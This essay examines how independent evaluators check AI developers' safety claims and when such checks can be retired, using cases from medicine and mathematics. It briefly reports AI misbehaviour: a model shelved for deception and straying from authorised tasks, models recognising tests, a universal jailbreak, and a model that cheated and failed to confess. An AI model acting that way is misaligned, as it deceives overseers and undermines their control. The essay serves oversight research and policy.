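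METR has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the same section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about using its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all the research itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see.

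METR reached these critical findings even though Anthropic controlled its access, which counts in favour of the arrangement. A tougher evaluator might still have found more.

### When a company's own tests stop a release

In-house testing can also lead a company to act against its short-term interests. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

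A company's decision to cancel its own product is stronger evidence of careful testing than a decision to approve it. Suppose a careful developer's tests would stop one model in 10 and a lenient developer's would stop one in 50. The careful developer approves 90% of its models and the lenient one 98%, so an outsider learns almost nothing from a single approval about which kind of developer made it. A cancellation is more informative because the careful developer is five times as likely to cancel a model.

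But OpenAI wrote the standard and could have lowered it. The cancellation shows that in-house tests can work without an outsider forcing the company to act, but one case doesn't show how reliably they work. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often OpenAI missed similar problems or released models despite them.

### When outsiders agree with the company

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The institute wrote that this supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity risk.

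The test measured what the models could do with their safeguards switched off. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore supports OpenAI's assessment of the danger, but not any claim about how well OpenAI controls that danger.

The agreement is still useful because a company could have reasons to set such a rating too low or too high. A low rating makes a product easier to sell, while a high one advertises how powerful the product is. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complaining of "fear-based marketing" in a discussion of Anthropic's Mythos model.

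OpenAI's safeguards were harder for the institute to check. When it tested GPT-5.5 in April, its experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own tests showed the final version blocked every serious attack they had confirmed. But the institute couldn't properly test the final version, so users had only OpenAI's word that the new safeguards worked.

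### Two scores for o3

An older case shows that a company and an outside evaluator can publish very different results without either being wrong. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that created the benchmark, tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%.

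The two tests differed in several ways. OpenAI's higher figure came from letting the model use a lot of computing power on each problem, and its chart also showed a lower figure closer to Epoch's. The o3 that OpenAI released was a different model from the one it had announced. Epoch also used a newer version of the benchmark, with 290 problems instead of 180.

The gap therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI made up its score. But most people remembered the higher score, which the released model couldn't match. Epoch's test was more relevant to them because it used the released model.

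Epoch wasn't fully independent of OpenAI either. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch did not disclose this until OpenAI announced o3. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. An outside evaluator can report a lower score than the company did and still depend on it for money, so a critical result doesn't prove independence.

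### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act leaves most of the evaluation to the developer. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce any serious risks. They must also test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, but they can do this themselves or use outsiders. The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so. For most of the uses that the Act calls high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the provider can itself certify that the system follows the rules.

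The EU's voluntary Code of Practice requires more of developers who sign it, and following it is one way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to test their most capable models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searches early and can't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk.

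The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but the developer runs the search for one. A company that offered poor terms or too little time might fail to find anyone, and would then have a valid reason to go ahead without an evaluator.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to use any. Transformer reported in April 2026 that AVERI, a group that promotes AI audits, had endorsed an Illinois bill to verify whether companies follow their own safety policies.

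The federal government also tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. According to Transformer, companies allow this testing but have no obligation to act on the results. Several companies have since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

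A court has good reason to ask for strong evidence before it stops a company from releasing a product, but the government may struggle to provide that evidence in time if the developer holds most of it. METR's assessment took eleven weeks even with the company's cooperation, and its main conclusion still had a wide margin of error.

### The case for testing in-house

Developers know their models better than anyone. They can test early versions during training, see how employees use them, and change an experiment the same day if it isn't working. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as a supplement to its own. An outsider who receives only the finished model, shortly before release, can't replace this internal testing.

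Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company before release. Many risks depend on internal procedures, such as whether the company monitors everything its models do. And a model may recognise that it is being tested, so its behaviour in the test may not show how it behaves in use.

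Apollo argues that outsiders therefore need the same access as employees. Apollo is an evaluator that wants to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But its first two reasons apply to any outsider who sees only the finished model.

Outside evaluation can also be slow. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would have made in more than seven months at the old rate. A careful review may be out of date by the time it is published, unless the evaluators are already inside the company when the work begins.

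Secrecy is harder to deal with. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their reasoning and conclusions. This is a sensible alternative to full publication, but the public then has to trust the evaluators, so it matters who they are and what they depend on.

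### What evaluators depend on

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for these assessments. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still relies on developers for access to their models and data. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could stop cooperating, and that possibility could put pressure on METR.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

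Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its criticism of the August report. That criticism is evidence against the idea that METR would approve whatever Anthropic said, but it doesn't address the point about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank can't remove them.

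In October, Anthropic gave METR staff more access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the staff have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require some redactions. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

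The terms vary a good deal:

| Evaluation | What the evaluators could use | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, April 2026 | The model and an earlier version of its safeguards | They could not verify the final safeguards |
| METR's review of misalignment risk at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto publication |
| METR's study of AI-driven research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic could refuse requests and redact non-public information |
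| Apollo's work at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and discussions with staff | OpenAI can request redactions and decline to confirm what staff say |

A developer doesn't always use its power to redact or veto a review. Anthropic made no redactions to METR's October review, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but kept its conclusions. Still, evaluators who know that a company can veto their work might soften it in advance, and readers would see no sign of that.

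Apollo's terms are better in some respects. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks, but it could also hide a problem that staff know about and never wrote down. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

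Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. Such work may make models safer, but it gives the public little reason to trust OpenAI's conclusions.

### Making evaluators less dependent

Accreditation could guarantee that evaluators have the necessary skills and meet basic standards of independence. Anthropic already has its own criteria, including that evaluators have expertise in advanced models and own no shares in the company they evaluate. It would be better if someone other than the developer set the criteria and decided who met them. But accreditation wouldn't be enough by itself. The pollution auditors in Gujarat were certified and still submitted false readings while the factories chose and paid them.

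Governments could also appoint the evaluators, perhaps at random, as Anthropic has proposed. Developers could pay into a common fund, as American companies do for the board that inspects their auditors. Random assignment would help less while the field is so small. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if there were only four suitable evaluators, one that had upset a developer might soon be assigned to it again and need its cooperation.

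Publicly funded institutes such as AISI don't depend on developers for money, but they still depend on them for access. The GPT-5.5 case shows why a legal right of access would have to be specific. It would need to cover the final safeguards, with enough time to test them, and models that the company uses internally and never releases. Otherwise a developer could comply with the law and still withhold the version it releases or uses internally.

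A developer could still ignore an evaluator that had guaranteed access. A law could require the developer to publish a response to each serious finding, or let a regulator delay a release while it investigated one. The power to delay would need limits, since a false alarm could hold up a useful model. A short delay with a fixed end date would be less disruptive than an open-ended ban, and the regulator would not have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent to impose one.

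Secrecy needs a separate solution, because an accredited evaluator with full access may still have to keep most of the evidence confidential. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted report. A regulator with technical staff could do this more routinely and decide whether each redaction was justified. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter as well as access. A second team could repeat a random part of METR's analysis using the original records, much as engineers repeated some of the pollution readings in Gujarat. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but it would know whether two separate teams had drawn the same conclusion from it.

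## When can a check be dropped or replaced?

Accredited evaluators, random assignment and repeated analyses would add to the checks on AI companies. Every check takes time and money, and some will stop being worth it. To remove one safely, people need to know what it was for and whether it worked.

### The case against permanent checks

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), the Harvard law professor Vermeule calls the maxim that no one should judge their own cause a "misleading half-truth". He points out that American public law constantly departs from it. Many legislatures set their members' pay. Supreme Court justices decide for themselves whether they are too biased to hear a case, and nobody can appeal. Federal agencies investigate companies, prosecute them and decide the cases under rules the agencies wrote.

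Vermeule accepts that people favour themselves, but argues that the drawbacks of using an impartial judge can outweigh the harm from bias. The simplest drawbacks are expense and delay. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, players call their own lines because referees for every match would be too expensive.

Requiring impartiality can also reduce expertise. People with a stake in a decision have the most reason to learn about it, so a rule that excludes them often excludes those who know most. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors, charge them and then rule on the charges. It reasoned that banning this combination of roles would invalidate too many procedures that were working well.

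An institution can also lose its independence if someone else judges its affairs. At the US Constitutional Convention, James Madison thought it indecent for members of Congress to set their own pay. But he also opposed letting the states pay them, because members would then depend on the states. By the same reasoning, an evaluator with the power to block a model could use that power to demand other things from the developer.

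The remaining drawback of a neutral body is the loss of what Vermeule calls "energy". People with something at stake tend to act, while a neutral body may act late or not at all. Alexander Hamilton used a similar argument to defend the president's power to pardon rebels, even though a president might be protecting allies. A quick pardon could end a rebellion, but the chance might pass while the legislature assembled.

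Sometimes nobody impartial is available. Some American states use independent commissions to draw electoral districts, but in 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of that state's commission. AI evaluation has the same difficulty. A government may want to use the models it evaluates or to stay ahead of other countries, and a rival developer has an interest in the result.

Vermeule therefore recommends optimal precautions instead of maximal ones. Where some protections already exist, another is worth adding only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The added protection can also be a stricter voting rule instead of a new judge. For example, the Constitution lets each chamber of Congress expel its own members but requires a two-thirds vote, so that a bare majority can't purge its opponents.

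This is a strong argument against requiring a separate evaluator for everything. It requires defenders of a check to say what harm it prevents and why a less burdensome measure wouldn't be enough. It is weaker when applied to AI companies, because most of Vermeule's examples happen in public. Voters can find out what legislators pay themselves, and a tennis player can see roughly where the ball landed, but outsiders often can't see how a developer tested its model. Even in tennis, Vermeule writes, self-serving calls become more common as the match goes on.

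### A checklist that hospitals may not have used

A check can also be hard to evaluate because nobody knows whether people are doing it. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through together. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to New Delhi. Deaths fell by almost half. The WHO estimated that using it everywhere would prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's health service started a national programme within weeks.

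In 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before 101 hospitals adopted the checklist with about 106,000 afterwards, and found no significant reduction in deaths or complications.

A later randomised trial had more favourable results. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist in stages at two Norwegian hospitals, using groups that did not yet have it as a comparison. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015), complications fell sharply and patients went home 0.8 days sooner on average, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

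| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| 101 hospitals in Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Two hospitals in Norway | 1.6% | 1.0% | 19.9% | about 12% |

If the checklist had cut Ontario's death rate by the same proportion as in the first study, the rate would have fallen to about 0.38%. The 95% range for the later rate was 0.60% to 0.70%, which rules out an effect that large but not a smaller one. The odds of death could have fallen by as much as 20%.

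One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams didn't use the checklists as they reported. The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* quotes Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who thought the checklist probably "was not actually used". The evidence of compliance came from the hospitals' own reports, and almost all the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%. In Britain, an observational study found 55% compliance with checklists before surgery and 9% with those after it.

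After a Dutch hospital made the checklist compulsory, teams completed all of it for only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell only for patients whose teams had completed it. But Urbach and colleagues think differences between the patients probably explain much of this pattern. For example, a team rushing to save someone's life may skip the checklist.

Ontario also didn't require formal team training, which most of the other studies that found large effects had included. Leape thought three months was too short to see a benefit. Alternatively, the original result may have been inflated. Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching, and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an improvement.

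Ontario's patients were also at lower risk to begin with (about 60% of the operations didn't involve a hospital stay), so there were fewer problems for a check to catch. But this doesn't explain everything, because deaths did not fall significantly among emergency patients either, who were at higher risk (4.51% died before the change and 4.12% after).

These results don't show whether the checklist was ineffective in Ontario or whether teams were just ticking the boxes. An ineffective check should be dropped, but an unused one might only need better training and supervision. A rule on AI could leave the same doubt if it only requires a record of whether a developer used an outside evaluator, and not of what the evaluator could examine or whether anything changed.

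### Reading mammograms once instead of twice

Breast screening is a better example of how to cut back a check. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an analysis in which the second reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. But the second reading takes a lot of time, and many countries have too few breast radiologists.

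The Swedish trial, MASAI, tested whether AI could take over much of the second reader's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the Transpara system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

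Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that screening in the AI group detected 29% more cancers per 1,000 women with 44% fewer readings.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
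| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row matters most for safety because a cancer that radiologists miss may show up before the next screening, and such cancers tend to be more dangerous. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group could have at most 20% more of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) found 12% fewer, with a 95% range from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result narrowly met the limit.

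This finding depended on independent evidence. Researchers led from Lund University ran the trial with charity and public money, so the company that makes Transpara did not judge its own product. Several of the researchers worked at the clinic that read the mammograms, and the clinic could benefit from a lower workload. But random assignment and a limit set in advance gave them little room to favour the AI, and they couldn't control which women later developed cancer. There was also an early safety check after 80,000 women had joined. The trial could continue only if the AI group's detection rate was above 3 per 1,000, and it was 6.1.

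The trial doesn't show that the second radiologist was useless. In the AI group, risk scores and marks from the AI replaced most second readings, so the AI may have made up for a real loss. The second reading also wasn't fully independent, because the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. A radiologist still read every mammogram.

Other evidence suggests that screening programmes could go further. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which an AI and one radiologist found at least as many cancers as two radiologists did. The AI alone found about 2% fewer than the two radiologists, within the limit the researchers allowed.

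In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) warns that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also tested one version of one system at a single reading centre. The final results came out nearly five years after the first woman joined. AI developers now replace their models within months, so a similar trial of a chatbot could easily finish after the model had been withdrawn.

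### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, software can do most of an evaluator's work. To use a proof checker such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A small program then tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. A proof that passes is equally valid whether it came from a great mathematician or from an AI model that often makes things up.

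This makes it practical to check work that is too long for people to read carefully. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of finite groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026), dozens of AI agents did the work in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. They also found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

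Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. An author who forgets this can prove a true statement that isn't the theorem they had in mind. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, the author can prove anything from them. Readers also need to know whether the proof relies on any extra, unproved assumptions.

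The same problem affects proofs about software. A proof that an AI agent never sends data to an unauthorised address is worthless if the definition of "authorised" covers every address. But reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the proof. People then have less to check and can concentrate on the part that software can't judge.

Only some claims can be checked with a formal proof. Nobody has a formal definition of good medical advice or of a model that is safe to release. A proof about such a claim would depend on a simplified definition, and people would have to decide whether the definition left out something important.

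### Training models to admit their faults

If models reliably reported their own mistakes, people would have less need for a separate judge. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to do this. After the model answered, they asked it for a "confession", a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty and kept that reward separate from the one for the original answer, so the model could admit to cheating without losing reward.

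The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 and tested it in situations designed to bring out problems such as invented facts and cheating on tests. The model often admitted what it had done, but the training improved its honesty only modestly. OpenAI reported that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, averaged across the tests.

That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so it understates how often the model fails to confess when it misbehaves. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. An admission is therefore useful evidence of a problem, but a clean report is much weaker evidence that there isn't one.

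Confessions also can't reveal mistakes that the model doesn't recognise. If it believes a wrong answer, it can honestly report no fault. And during training, something other than the model has to judge whether its confessions are honest. Better self-reporting might reduce how much of the model's work people have to check, but they would still need outside evidence of how often the reports are wrong.

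### When the evaluator can't understand the work

Stronger models may also make human checks less effective. Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that most people can tell when a first grader's maths is wrong, but few can judge PhD-level work. Checking can take a long time even for easier tasks. A bad summary of a book is obvious if it is gibberish, but if it reads well, the evaluator may have to read the book.

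An evaluator can be independent and still add little, because someone who can't follow the work will miss most of its mistakes. Such an evaluator may also make the result worse by rejecting good answers. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently failed to use much of the information the model could have provided. This was one trial with written cases and an old model, so it doesn't show that doctors should leave the diagnosis of real patients to a model.

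Human reviewers can also trust a model too much. In other studies that Sánchez reviewed, radiologists became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and training in how AI works didn't stop doctors from following bad advice. So reviewers may overrule a model when it is right and follow it when it is wrong, and they provide little protection if they can't tell whether it is right.

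Relying on AI may weaken the skills that human checks depend on. In one study, doctors who had started using AI routinely in colonoscopies found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, a better model could reduce both the number of errors and people's ability to catch the ones that remain.

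When people can't easily judge a piece of work, Huyen suggests testing whether it achieves its purpose, asking another AI to judge it, or comparing several systems. The first method is the most reliable where it is possible. It is easier to see who won a chess game than to judge the strength of a single move, and a program either passes its tests or doesn't. But results sometimes arrive too late, and nobody should find out whether a model is safe by releasing it and waiting for a disaster.

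An AI judge can read more than a person and may understand the work better, but it can share the blind spots of the model it is judging. Comparing systems can show which is better, but not whether any of them is safe. For important decisions, evaluators will probably need to combine these methods and keep people involved where they can still contribute, such as in setting the standard or investigating disagreements.

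The need for a check and the ability to provide a good one can therefore move in opposite directions. When an evaluator finds no mistakes, the model may have become very reliable, or the evaluator may no longer understand it. One way to find out is to plant known errors in the work and count how many the evaluator catches. If the evaluator misses most of them, the check needs to be replaced, and its clean results don't justify dropping checks altogether.

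### Conditions for retiring a check

The reason people introduced a check determines what would justify retiring it. Each of the four reasons for separate evaluation suggests a different condition for retiring a check and a different test of whether that condition has been met.

| Reason for the check | When the check can go | How to test this |
|---|---|---|
| Divided attention | The worker or an automatic alarm handles emergencies as well as a separate monitor does | Stage emergencies at the busiest moments, with and without the monitor |
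| Shared blind spots | The errors that only this check catches do less harm than the check costs | Randomly leave out the check on some of the work, and compare the results |
| Conflicting incentives | The worker no longer gains from a favourable verdict, or another safeguard cancels the gain | Have someone the worker didn't choose repeat a random sample, and see whether the differences favour the worker |
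| Convincing outsiders | Outsiders can confirm the claim without trusting the worker | Ask a sceptical outsider to reach the same verdict from the available evidence |

A test of divided attention has to include the moments when the worker is busiest. An operator-anesthetist might cope well in hundreds of routine cases and still fail when a patient bleeds and stops breathing at the same time. An AI agent that monitors its own actions should face a staged attack during a difficult task. If it misses attacks that a separate monitor catches, the separate monitor should stay.

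The test for blind spots can follow the MASAI trial. The people running the test should decide in advance how much worse the results may get, stop early if results fall below a safe level, and look separately at the hardest tasks. They also need to measure results in a way that neither the worker nor the old check controls, such as waiting to see whether patients develop cancer or running the finished code.

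Leaving out a check at random to see whether it matters works only where mistakes are common enough to count and mild enough to risk. Nobody could ethically do this to see whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, and showing that a very rare disaster won't happen usually takes an impractical number of trials. For these dangers, a developer would need other evidence before dropping a check, such as tests showing that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. Without such evidence, the check should stay, even if it never finds anything.

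Conflicting incentives are harder to test for, because a clean record may result from the check itself. A factory that reports honestly while inspectors repeat some of its readings may stop doing so when they leave. Reducing the inspections in steps and keeping a small random sample would be safer than ending them all at once. The check on an AI developer could be dropped only if the developer gained nothing from a favourable verdict or faced some other safeguard, such as a large penalty for errors that outsiders would be likely to discover.

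A published formal proof can already meet the condition for convincing outsiders, because anyone with a computer can run the checker and read the statement it proves. A developer's claim that its model is safe to release usually can't, because outsiders rarely see all the evidence and can't confirm that the records are complete.

Many checks serve more than one purpose and shouldn't be dropped until every condition that applies to them is met. An engineer who uses a second AI agent to find bugs mostly cares about blind spots, and can drop the agent once it stops finding enough bugs. An outside review of a developer's risk report is also needed because of the developer's incentives and because the public needs evidence it can trust. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes in the report, but those other reasons for the review would remain.

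A new model can bring back problems that its predecessor didn't have, so when a model changes substantially, any retired check should return until someone repeats the tests. The people who bear the risk, or someone acting for them, should decide whether to retire a check. A hospital could decide for a model that reads its scans. For a model that could endanger the wider public, a regulator or another body that the developer doesn't control should decide.
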